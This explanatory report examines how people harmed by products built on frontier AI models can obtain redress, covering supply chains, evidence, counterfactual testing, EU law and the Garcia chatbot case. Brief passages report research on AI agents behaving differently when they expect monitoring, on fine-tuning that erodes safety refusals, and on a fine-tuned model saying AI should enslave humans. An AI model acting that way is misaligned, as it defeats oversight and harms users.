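# Redress for harm caused by a frontier AI model built into many products

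## What would count as redress, and who stands between the harmed person and the lab?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually able to write, reason, produce code and operate other software. Only a few companies train such models, and they sell access to other businesses, which build the models into their own products, such as customer-service chats, coding tools and health apps. One model can therefore be part of thousands of products with nothing in their names to show it.

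When a product built on a frontier AI model harms someone, redress is whatever puts the wrong right. It is usually money, but it can also include correction of the fault, an explanation, an acknowledgement, and steps to prevent the same harm from happening again. Existing routes to redress include lawsuits over negligence or defective products, insurance, and funds that compensate injured people regardless of fault. AI products make these routes harder to use because several companies may stand between the injured person and the company that trained the model, and each may have shaped what the product does.

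### From the lab to the patient

The lab is the company that trains a frontier model and supplies it to others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI product into stages. In pre-training, the lab runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a narrower set of examples, such as radiology images, to improve it at a particular job. In integration, developers join the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful text. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system built around it. Developers then release the product to the public and continue to adjust it.

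Different companies can carry out different stages, and a lab can share its model with them in two ways. It can offer an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to a model running on the lab's or a cloud company's computers and receive answers. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour) for anyone to download. The choice affects redress because a lab can repair or withdraw a model it runs itself but cannot call back downloaded copies.

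A fine-tuner is a company that trains an existing model further on its own data. An integrator builds a model into an app. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product on or for other people, such as a hospital or a bank, although some writers use the term for the company that adapts the model. One firm may hold several of these roles. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes companies that build a system in-house, companies that build on someone else's API, and companies that have a supplier build or fine-tune a system for them.

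Health care already has examples. Vanderbilt Health, an American health system, has an assistant that asks patients follow-up questions and drafts a fuller message to their clinic, which they can edit or ignore. It runs on an OpenAI model that Vanderbilt reaches through Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a lab, a cloud company and a health system are all involved in providing it. Other patients get an assistant through Epic, a medical software company, which adds another company to the chain. More than 195 million patients use Epic's MyChart portal, according to Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*. The portal now includes Emmie, an assistant that answers patients' questions about their records. A hospital group announced in August 2026 that it was offering Emmie to its patients, according to Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026). Epic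 builds outside language models "like GPT-4" into its software, according to its product page *Artificial Intelligence*, but the page describes the software in general, and Emmie may use a different model.

Many AI products are built on the same few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Nearly all of them rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Most do not by default tell users or third parties that they are AI, and a person who may not know that an AI was involved is poorly placed to ask whose it was. The index leaves out specialised products such as medical ones, so it is indirect evidence for health care.

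### Who knows what

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add to the chain the recipient, who experiences the effects of an AI system without having had any part in producing them. They also describe how knowledge is divided along the chain. The lab knows the model's limits and typical failures but not how others will use it. The companies that adapt the model know more about its use, but are often smaller and less technically able. The organisation that deploys it knows the setting best, but may not know about faults that someone earlier in the chain has already found. Commercial secrecy is one reason for this, but sometimes nobody has noticed a risk because it arises only from the way two companies' components interact.

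From this, Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole burden on any one company would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Their subject is regulation, and Microsoft, itself a supplier in such chains, funded the research. Their point matters for fairness between companies, but much less for the injured person, who needs someone to pay first and can leave the companies to argue over shares later. Wang, Selbst and colleagues note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that product liability law already works roughly like this. They also argue that distance from the harm should not exempt the labs, which keep control of core components and have great market power over everyone downstream.

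### The symptom assistant

In an invented case, a lab supplies a frontier model by API. A software firm of 30 people fine-tunes the model on medical conversations and sells the result under its own brand as a symptom assistant. A chain of clinics buys the assistant for its patients. One patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant's answer is yes. The patient takes both, suffers kidney failure, and loses 600,000 euros in medical costs and earnings.

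The wrong answer could have come from several places. Perhaps the lab's model had the interaction wrong from the start. Perhaps it had the interaction right, and the firm's fine-tuning, meant to make the assistant sound reassuring, trained the caution out of it. The firm's app might have failed to pass on the patient's age or kidney history. Or the clinics, despite a warning in the instructions, might have told patients that they could rely on the assistant without asking a pharmacist. Each version points to a different company, and all of them look the same on the patient's phone. (How to tell them apart is a technical and legal problem of its own.)

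### What the patient would have to prove

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets an injured person sue even if they had no contract with the defendant. The compensation a court awards is called damages.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The patient would have to show that a company owed patients some care, that it fell short (by skipping obvious tests on drug interactions, say), and that this failure led to the injury. Negligence generally covers only kinds of harm that the company could reasonably have foreseen. For example, courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues regard this limit as a serious obstacle to claims against labs, because the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee most of its uses.

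The telephone comparison looks weaker for medical questions than for most others. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that launched their own health products in early 2026, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). A lab that sells health products would find it hard to argue that it never expected anyone to ask its model about medicines, even if it had never heard of this particular assistant.

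Under strict product liability, a maker or seller is liable if a defect in its product caused harm, however careful the company was. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, and it defines a product as defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A patient can surely expect an assistant sold for health questions not to approve a dangerous combination of medicines. It is less clear whether people can expect the same of the general-purpose model underneath, and the lab's lawyers would argue that they can't.

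Both kinds of claim require causation, a link between the fault and the harm. In the symptom-assistant case, did the two medicines cause the kidney failure, or was the patient's kidney disease already advancing? Would the patient have taken both anyway, because a doctor had prescribed them? And for a claim against the lab, did the error come from the lab's model or from the software firm's changes to it? Wang and colleagues think this last question is unusually hard. Makers of ordinary components can argue about whether a brake or a battery was at fault because it stays a separate part of the car. Once a firm has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the original model from the changes, so courts must work through each modification and its effects, which makes lawsuits longer and more expensive.

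The injured person usually has the burden of proof, meaning they must convince the court and will lose if the evidence leaves the matter open. That burden can decide a case like this one before anyone reaches the merits, because the companies hold nearly all the technical evidence. The EU's directive keeps the burden on the claimant by default but lightens it with several presumptions.

### Which harms count

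The kidney failure is easy to classify as a type of harm because bodily injury is the central concern of tort law, and the 600,000 euros follow from that injury. Other harms from the same assistant would be treated differently. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the EU's directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive has an unusually explicit list of harms.

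| Harm | How the symptom assistant might cause it | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | Wrong advice on two medicines leads to kidney failure | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
| Psychological injury | A false cancer warning leads to a depression that needs treatment | Yes, if medically recognised and certified |
| Loss of data | A fault wipes a patient's private health diary | Yes, unless the data serve professional purposes or the patient can restore them for free |
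| Money loss alone | The patient pays for a private test that nobody needed | No |
| Discrimination | Patients from one ethnic group get worse advice, without injury | No |
| Breach of privacy | Patients' questions leak to strangers | No; data protection law applies |

Compensation for pain and suffering depends on each country's own law. The exclusions apply only to harms that occur on their own. If the worse advice to one ethnic group led to a missed diagnosis and an injury, the injured patients could claim for the injury. The directive also leaves other legal routes open, so a patient who loses only money may still be able to claim under a contract, if there is one. Only human beings can claim under the directive, so the clinic chain would have to rely on its agreement with the software firm, even if its reputation and income suffered badly.

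### Six tests of redress

Winning a lawsuit is one way to obtain redress, but it may bring very little. The most widely known standard for judging redress from the injured person's side is the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Principle 25 lists remedies including apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, fines and guarantees of non-repetition.

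Under Principle 22, a company that caused or contributed to the harm should provide redress or cooperate in it. If the harm is linked to the company's products only through a business relationship, the company may help but need not. If the lab's own model was wrong about the medicines, the lab contributed. If the software firm's fine-tuning introduced the error, the lab could argue that the harm was only linked to its product. Applying even this soft standard therefore requires finding where the fault arose.

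Principle 31 has eight criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts. A procedure should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. One that a company runs itself should also rest on dialogue with the people affected. These are mostly criteria for a process, and a good process can end in a poor result. The United Nations' *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2017), by an expert working group, makes exactly this complaint, and adds that remedies themselves should be accessible, affordable, adequate and timely. For a person harmed by an AI product, the two documents boil down to six questions:

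1. Can the person learn whom to claim from? The patient knows the clinic and perhaps the assistant's brand name. Neither need reveal the lab. A procedure is accessible, under Principle 31, only if the people it exists for know about it.
2. Can the person afford to prove the claim? The patient needs a kidney specialist and probably someone who can test an AI model. The equitable criterion is about reasonable access to information, advice and expertise, and the commentary to Principle 26 names legal costs and the difficulty of finding a lawyer among the common barriers.
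3. Can the person collect from someone able to pay? A firm of 30 people may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little money or insurance to pay what a court awards. None of the eight criteria deals with this directly. It follows from the working group's demand for an adequate outcome.
4. Will payment come in reasonable time? A predictable procedure has an indicative time frame for each stage. The working group also wants the person's situation to count, and a patient who cannot work needs the money sooner than a company needs certainty.
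5. Can the person get the fault corrected? At the least, the assistant should stop approving that combination of medicines. Brown warns that small companies selling directly to customers may lack the access or ability to fix such faults themselves.
6. Can the person trust that the source of the fault will change? This combines continuous learning with the guarantees of non-repetition in Principle 25, and with legitimacy, since a promise from a company that nobody can hold to account is worth little.

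The list has no separate test for apology, though it matters more than the money to some people. It also has no separate test for whether people can complain without fear of reprisal, which was a concern of the working group.

A remedy can pass one of the fifth and sixth tests without passing the other. The software firm could meet this patient's complaint by adding a rule to its app that blocks any answer about those two medicines. The lab's model would be unchanged, so if the error began there, another firm's pharmacy app built on the same model could still give the same answer.

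## How can a harmed person find out which model was involved and where it failed?

The patient in the symptom-assistant case starts with a phone, a brand name and a wrong answer. To claim from anyone except the clinics, the patient has to find out which company's part failed. The first steps are to save the exchange, get the companies to keep their records, and learn which model and version produced the answer. An expert needs this evidence to determine whether the fault lies in the lab's base model, the software firm's fine-tuning, the app built around the model, or the clinics' use of it. The records have to be saved early, but the expert's work, which is probably the most expensive part, can happen a year later.

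### Saving the exchange and naming the model

The patient should save the whole conversation, with dates and times, along with whatever the app asked about age, illnesses and medicines. Earlier messages affect later answers, so a screenshot of the one bad reply is not enough.

Even a full set of screenshots shows only what the patient saw. Before a question reaches the model, the app usually adds hidden instructions (the system prompt) and sometimes passages from reference documents. Only the software firm's logs, and perhaps the lab's, record what the model received, and companies delete logs on a schedule. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted data sent through its API after 30 days, and a patient with kidney failure could easily spend that long in treatment before thinking about a claim. The patient or a lawyer can send a preservation letter that identifies the account and the time of the exchange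 and asks the company to stop deletion. The patient may know only the clinics, so the letter should ask them to forward it to the software firm and the lab.

In the EU, people can use data protection law to get both the log and the names cheaply. Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, normally free and within a month, and a health conversation is personal data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people can generally ask for the actual names of the organisations that received their data. An app that works through an API sends the patient's words to a lab or a cloud company, so a proper reply should name at least one of them. This doesn't work if the software firm downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, because the lab then receives no data and need not be named.

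The patient needs to know the exact model as well as the lab that made it. Labs sell several models at once and replace them often, and an app may request a model by a general name that points to whichever version is newest. A test in June could therefore run on a different model from the one that gave the wrong answer in March, even though the name is the same. The log should show the exact version, the fine-tuned version built on it, the system prompt, any documents the app added, and the settings that control how random the model's word choices are.

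### How often does the public record name the companies?

A patient might hope that journalists or earlier victims have already done some of the tracing. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, which rely heavily on news reports, and matched 1,901 of them to filings that the companies had made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before and after the harm. In half of the cases, no filing had warned investors about that kind of harm.

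Their coding scheme is close to one a lawyer would use. Claude Opus 5.5 read every incident record and its linked articles to identify the deployer, the provider and the upstream provider. The provider developed the system and put it on the market under its own name, and the upstream provider supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. In the symptom-assistant case, the clinics would be the deployers, the software firm would be the provider and, if the model itself was at fault, the lab would be the upstream provider. For each role, Claude recorded whether the material named the party, described it without naming it ("a US regional bank") or left it unknown. Private users of AI had their own category. A smaller model independently coded a tenth of the incidents. The two models' agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 on providers and 0.66 to 0.84 on deployers, on a scale where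 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The paper doesn't report how often the party in each role could be named, the figure a harmed person would most want, but some of its other counts give an idea. Among 3,828 incidents of malicious use, such as scams, the records named no responsible party in 1,706, or 45%. That is a poor guide to harm from a branded health product, whose seller is at least visible. Upstream companies are harder to identify, and counting them as well added only 53 incidents to the 1,901, mostly through Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The true number of traceable labs must be higher, because the count covers only companies that file with the SEC. It leaves out OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

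In one of the paper's worked examples, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. The incident record lists Amazon as the deployer but does not identify the machine's maker. Companies seldom supply such missing information themselves, and they reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their own filings.

Naming a company is easier than showing that its part caused the harm. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggested this might be partly because a causal link is hard to prove.

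### Rerunning the patient's question

With the logs, an expert can run a counterfactual test, which checks what the assistant would have answered if one part of it had been different. The expert sends the patient's exact conversation to the lab's base model, to the fine-tuned model on its own, and to the full app with its hidden instructions and documents.

Each version has to answer the question many times, because a language model chooses its words partly by chance. An app that gives the dangerous answer 10% of the time will still give ten safe answers in a row about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A company that reruns the question once and gets a safe answer therefore has almost no evidence that its product is sound.

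Suppose that each version answers 1,000 times. The results below are invented.

| Version | Answers approving the two medicines | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 90 of 1,000 | 9% |
| Full app | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

The rise from 1% to 9% is far too large to be luck, so on this question the fine-tuning made the error about nine times as common. The rise from 9% to 10% could easily be luck, because with 1,000 answers from each version, such a difference often shifts by a percentage point or more by chance. An 80% chance of telling the two rates apart would require about 13,500 answers from each version. These results therefore don't show whether the app's instructions made the error more common.

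But the patient received only one answer, and nobody can replay that moment, so an expert can at best estimate the probability that the answer would have been safe without the suspect part. This takes a fourth run, with the lab's original model inside the firm's app. If that combination fails 2% of the time and the real product fails 10% of the time, then about 8 of every 10 of the product's wrong answers are due to the fine-tuning: (10 − 2) / 10 = 80%. A US civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and 80% would be strong evidence against the software firm.

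But suppose the fourth run fails 8% of the time. Then either the app's instructions or the fine-tuning alone is enough to produce most of the wrong answers, and removing just one of them would have prevented this patient's wrong answer only one or two times in ten. If one company had done the fine-tuning and another had written the instructions, each could use these figures to argue that the wrong answer would probably have come anyway. Even when a test finds no single decisive part, someone may still be at fault, and a court would need some other rule to decide the case.

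The same method can check smaller suspicions, such as whether the app failed to pass on the patient's kidney history. The expert can add the history and run the question again, and a fall from 10% to 1% would point to the missing data. Rerunning the question won't show what part the clinics played. The evidence for that is in leaflets, staff instructions and the software firm's warnings.

Even very clear rates leave much of the claim unproved. A ninefold increase does not show that the firm was careless, since it may have run sensible tests that missed the problem. The lab may still be liable too, because a model that approves a dangerous combination once in every hundred answers may itself be defective. The patient also has to prove that the answer led to the kidney failure.

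### Why the companies' own explanations are weak evidence

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied what happens when each company explains its own part of an AI product and the explanations are combined. Like Wang and colleagues, they hold that the parts blend together, and they add that different combinations of base model and later changes can produce the same finished behaviour. The counterfactual test therefore needs access to the lab's model as well as to the product, although combining the companies' explanations would be simpler.

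The researchers defined an explanation as an estimate of how much each input feature pushed the system towards its output. They proved that when each company can examine only its own part and must rely on its supplier's explanation for the rest, the errors can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. They then simulated chains of small neural networks, varying the number of supplier layers and the number of suppliers per company. In 50 trials of 100 inputs each, they compared the explanation assembled from the companies' separate explanations with one made by someone who could query the whole chain. The difference between the two grew as chains became longer or wider. People who followed the assembled explanation to get a different decision would also have had to change more about themselves than necessary.

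These were toy networks making yes-or-no predictions, so the size of their error is a poor guide to how large it would be in a chain of commercial language models. The error should arise in the same way, though. If the clinics repeat what the software firm told them, and the firm is relying on what the lab told it, the patient has third-hand evidence.

### What spoils the test

Missing logs weaken a harmed person's case the most, because the expert has to guess what the model received and the opposing side will attack the guess.

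Labs also retire old versions. A successor may behave much better or worse, so testing it doesn't establish how the old version behaved. The retired model may still exist. Anthropic, for example, committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company lasts. But the public can't query those weights, so a claimant would need the lab's cooperation or a court order.

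Software firms often treat their system prompts as trade secrets. If the prompt stays hidden, the expert can test the models but not the app. The app may also have changed since the injury. A responsible firm that hears of a poisoned patient will block the dangerous answer immediately, so later tests may not reproduce the failure. The preservation letter should therefore ask the firm to keep the logs and a copy of the version that was running when the injury occurred.

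A model may also behave better when a conversation looks like a test. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research indicating that AI agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act differently when they don't. Replaying the patient's exact messages, with nothing that looks like a test, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards that it never touched

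Fine-tuning can also mislead an investigator about where to look, because experiments suggest that it can change a model's answers on subjects absent from the training data. Suppose the software firm's training data contained polite conversations about booking appointments and nothing about drug interactions. The firm would naturally argue that this data could not have affected an answer about two medicines, and an investigator who accepted that argument might wrongly rule out the fine-tuning as a cause.

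In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. They used Alpaca, a common set of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

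The damage can also spread to subjects far from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

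Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither measured mistakes about medicines. Refusing a harmful request is also a different skill from knowing which drugs interact dangerously. But the experiments do weaken the argument that training on one subject can't change behaviour on another, so an expert should test the fine-tuned model well beyond the subject of its training data.

The lab's earlier choices can also affect the model after fine-tuning. In a second experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. They trained some of the base models to be fair, meaning that the background should not sway the answer, and then fine-tuned them with separate fairness goals. Fine-tuning could undo the fairness built into the base model. But the stronger the original constraint, the more accuracy the fine-tuned models had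 to give up for fairness, and the base model's constraint mattered more than the one added later. If language models behave similarly, the software firm's changes could have removed the caution the lab built in, while the lab's design limited how well the firm could restore it.

Companies that fine-tune through an API will struggle to notice any of this because they can't inspect the model's weights. Williams and colleagues warn that these companies may weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, proposes that the law require fine-tuners to disclose risks and keep records. This rule would help the patient most if the records included the training data and test results from before and after fine-tuning.

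### What the EU AI Act makes companies record and share

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires several kinds of records that could serve as evidence. Most of these requirements cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. These are either standalone systems in listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, or AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one.

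Companies were due to comply with most of the high-risk rules from August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Duty | Who receives the evidence | From when |
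|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The companies, and regulators on request | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years | Regulators on request | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Makers of general-purpose models must document capabilities and limits for companies that build on them | Those companies | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
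| The original provider must help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one | That company | With the high-risk rules |
| Deployers must explain decisions based on standalone high-risk systems | The affected person | In practice, December 2027 |

The duty to help other companies is the most useful of these for a counterfactual test. Under the amended rule, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, a company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The original provider must then give that company technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A lab could also argue that it supplied a model rather than a system, in which case only the lighter documentation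 duty would apply.

Nearly all of this evidence goes to companies and regulators. The exception is the right to an explanation, which requires the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so it would help someone whom an authority had refused a benefit on an AI system's advice. It is a poor fit for the patient's case, because the patient asked a question and acted on the answer, and the clinics never made a decision. The assistant may also count as a medical device, which would put it among the regulated products. The right does not apply to those products, and the logging rules for them are likely to start only in 2028.

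Six months is also a short time to keep logs when the harmed person is seriously ill and has not yet found a lawyer. For now, European claimants depend mostly on data access requests, national courts and, for newer products, the product liability directive, which lets courts order disclosure and presume some facts in the claimant's favour.

### How US discovery compares

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's logging rules, but it gives claimants much stronger tools once a lawsuit begins. In pre-trial discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, send it written questions and examine its staff under oath. The federal rules also let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic material, wording that fits the counterfactual test well. Claimants can send similar demands to companies they have not sued, so a patient who sued only the clinics could seek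 logs from the software firm and the lab.

A company's duty to preserve evidence begins when it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, which is another reason to send a preservation letter early. If the company destroys logs to keep them from the claimant, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the logs were unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it. If the company loses them through carelessness, the judge can only remedy the disadvantage to the claimant.

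These powers can reach very large amounts of data. In May 2025, the judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Users worried about their privacy, and the continuing duty ended that September. A single patient's lawyer would ask for far less data and could probably get it with fewer objections, but would also have far less money for a legal fight.

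Judges can refuse discovery demands that cost too much for what is at stake, and can restrict access to trade secrets such as system prompts to lawyers and experts. The larger obstacle is that discovery normally starts only after the claimant has filed a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the claimant lacks the facts about the model. Someone who does not know which lab was involved can sometimes sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for an early order to reveal the name. The time limit for suing keeps running in the meantime, and many federal courts do not let a claimant add the real name after it has expired.

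## When can a US court hold the lab responsible for harm in someone else's product?

The patient's complaint usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before the patient can get the lab's files through discovery. In that motion, the lab argues that the patient would have no right to a remedy even if every alleged fact were true. The judge assumes those facts are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Tort law is mostly state law, so a complaint that fails in one state may succeed in another.

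A lab can argue that its model is not a product, that the model's words are protected speech, that the lab owed no duty to a stranger, or that another company's choices caused the harm. A Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death tested most of these arguments. Of the known cases, it comes closest to a ruling on the liability of a company that supported someone else's chatbot.

### The Garcia case

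Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. He grew withdrawn and became attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024, moments after that chatbot urged him to come home to it, he shot himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

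Google did not sell the app, but it had close ties to the company that did. That company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA as Google engineers. Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and in November 2021 the two left and set up the company. Google later sold it cloud computing and held a note convertible into its shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's model and brought both founders back.

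On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including those against Google. The court ruled only on allegations, which nobody ever had to prove. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several other families' suits. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, they did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. No appeal court reviewed the order, so other judges may follow or ignore it.

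### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products. Florida follows section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, which lists examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. One appeal court rejected a strict liability claim over the text and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Apps are harder to classify. A Florida trial court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when an injured person alleged that the app's design had distracted a driver.

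Judge Anne Conway drew a similar line in Garcia. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the missing age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within the app. In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this line illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

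The line would cause difficulty for the patient in the symptom-assistant case, whose injury came from one sentence of medical advice. A good lawyer would argue that the design was at fault, because the assistant answered a question about two medicines without asking about kidney disease or consulting a drug database. That argument works well against the software firm, which built the app, but less well against the lab. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that developers do not design a model's weights in the usual sense, because an automated process of trial and error finds them. Under California's standard instruction on design defects, jurors consider the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative design. That instruction is likely to confuse them if the complaint is that the lab tested too little.

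Other courts disagree on whether software is a product. A Missouri appeal court held in 2025 that Lyft's app is a product. A California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms are not, although it let negligence claims against them continue. Ramakrishnan concludes that no state court has clearly settled the question. If the patient lost on this question, the product claims would end but the negligence claim would remain, because negligence also covers services.

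### Are the model's words protected speech?

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and a court that awards damages for speech is restricting it. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Judge Conway accepted that the company could raise its customers' rights, much as a court had let a beer seller do for young men whom the law barred from buying beer.

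She was not prepared, however, to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech. Speech expresses something, and she doubted that a language model's output reflects a human being's expressive choice. She drew on a 2024 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about platforms that let AI decide which posts to remove. Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong. In his view, strings of words are speech by definition, and the real question is whose speech they are.

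VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that chatbots "are being treated as products, not speech". This overstates Garcia, because the judge left the speech question open and the case settled before she could return to it. VandeHei and Allen also expect that AI companies will not be able to use Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, because a chatbot's maker produces the text itself.

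Even if higher courts side with Goldman, the defence may matter less for medical advice than for role-play. Doctors also give advice in words, and patients can still sue them for malpractice.

### Did the lab owe the patient any care?

A negligence claim needs a duty of care. Garcia's lawyers argued that the defendants had a special relationship with Sewell, like that of a hospital with a patient in its custody, but the judge found no authority for extending the idea to an app. The lawyers succeeded with a more general Florida rule, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it owes them reasonable care. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants had known the dangers, and that was enough at the pleading stage.

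This rule suits a claim against a lab that sells API access. The lab can usually update its model, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, so it has some control over the risk for as long as the product runs. A lab that has published its weights has little of that control, so the argument about its duty would focus on its decision to publish.

Foreseeability is more contested. Wang and colleagues doubted that the maker of a general-purpose model can foresee most of its uses. But the labs have warned loudly about their own technology, and VandeHei and Allen expect claimants' lawyers to read those warnings to juries. They note that the most candid companies create the most evidence against themselves. A chief executive's warning about AI in general would do little for the patient's case, but a lab's written admission that its model makes mistakes about medicines would help much more.

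In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The patient has an easier argument on duty, because a bad answer to a health question involves no criminal whose plans the lab would have had to guess.

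The ordinary duty of care protects people mainly against bodily injury and damage to property. Ramakrishnan describes a gap he calls the "remedial black hole". Suppose a careless lab's AI sales agent defrauds a customer. The customer could sue a human agent for fraud, but a model cannot commit a tort. The customer may also have no negligence claim against the lab, because its carelessness caused only a loss of money. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person did them.

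### When the maker of a part is liable

Because Character Technologies had made the app, Garcia needed a legal theory that could reach Google. One was the component-part doctrine, which governs companies whose parts end up in other companies' products. Under the version that Judge Conway applied, a part maker can be liable in either of two situations:

- The part itself was defective, and it caused the harm.
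- The part maker substantially took part in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Here the part may be perfectly sound on its own.

Google replied that none of its own parts was in Character.AI and that it had taken no substantial part in any integration.

The judge first considered the weakest reading of Garcia's complaint, that the app only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made publicly available. On that reading, she concluded, Google had not supplied a part. She relied on an earlier Florida case about a generic drug whose maker had copied the brand-name drug's label. The court in that case rejected the plaintiff's argument that the brand-name companies had in effect supplied a part, the label. By the same logic, a lab that publishes a research paper does not become a part maker just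 because a rival uses the method.

But Garcia's complaint also alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development. If so, part of the product came from Google.

The judge pointed to Google's cloud services as its part in the integration. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies could not have built or maintained its products without them, and that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's specialised chips. The judge contrasted this with a case in which Johnson Controls had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case held that this was not substantial participation, since companies design most components to work inside some finished product. Finally, Garcia tied the defect to the model by alleging that its human-like manner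 had led Sewell to read too much into its words.

The order is weakest where it infers integration from cloud services. Renting chips to a company is not obviously the same as helping to build a model into its app, and at trial Garcia would have needed evidence that Google's engineers helped with the integration.

### How aiding and abetting differed

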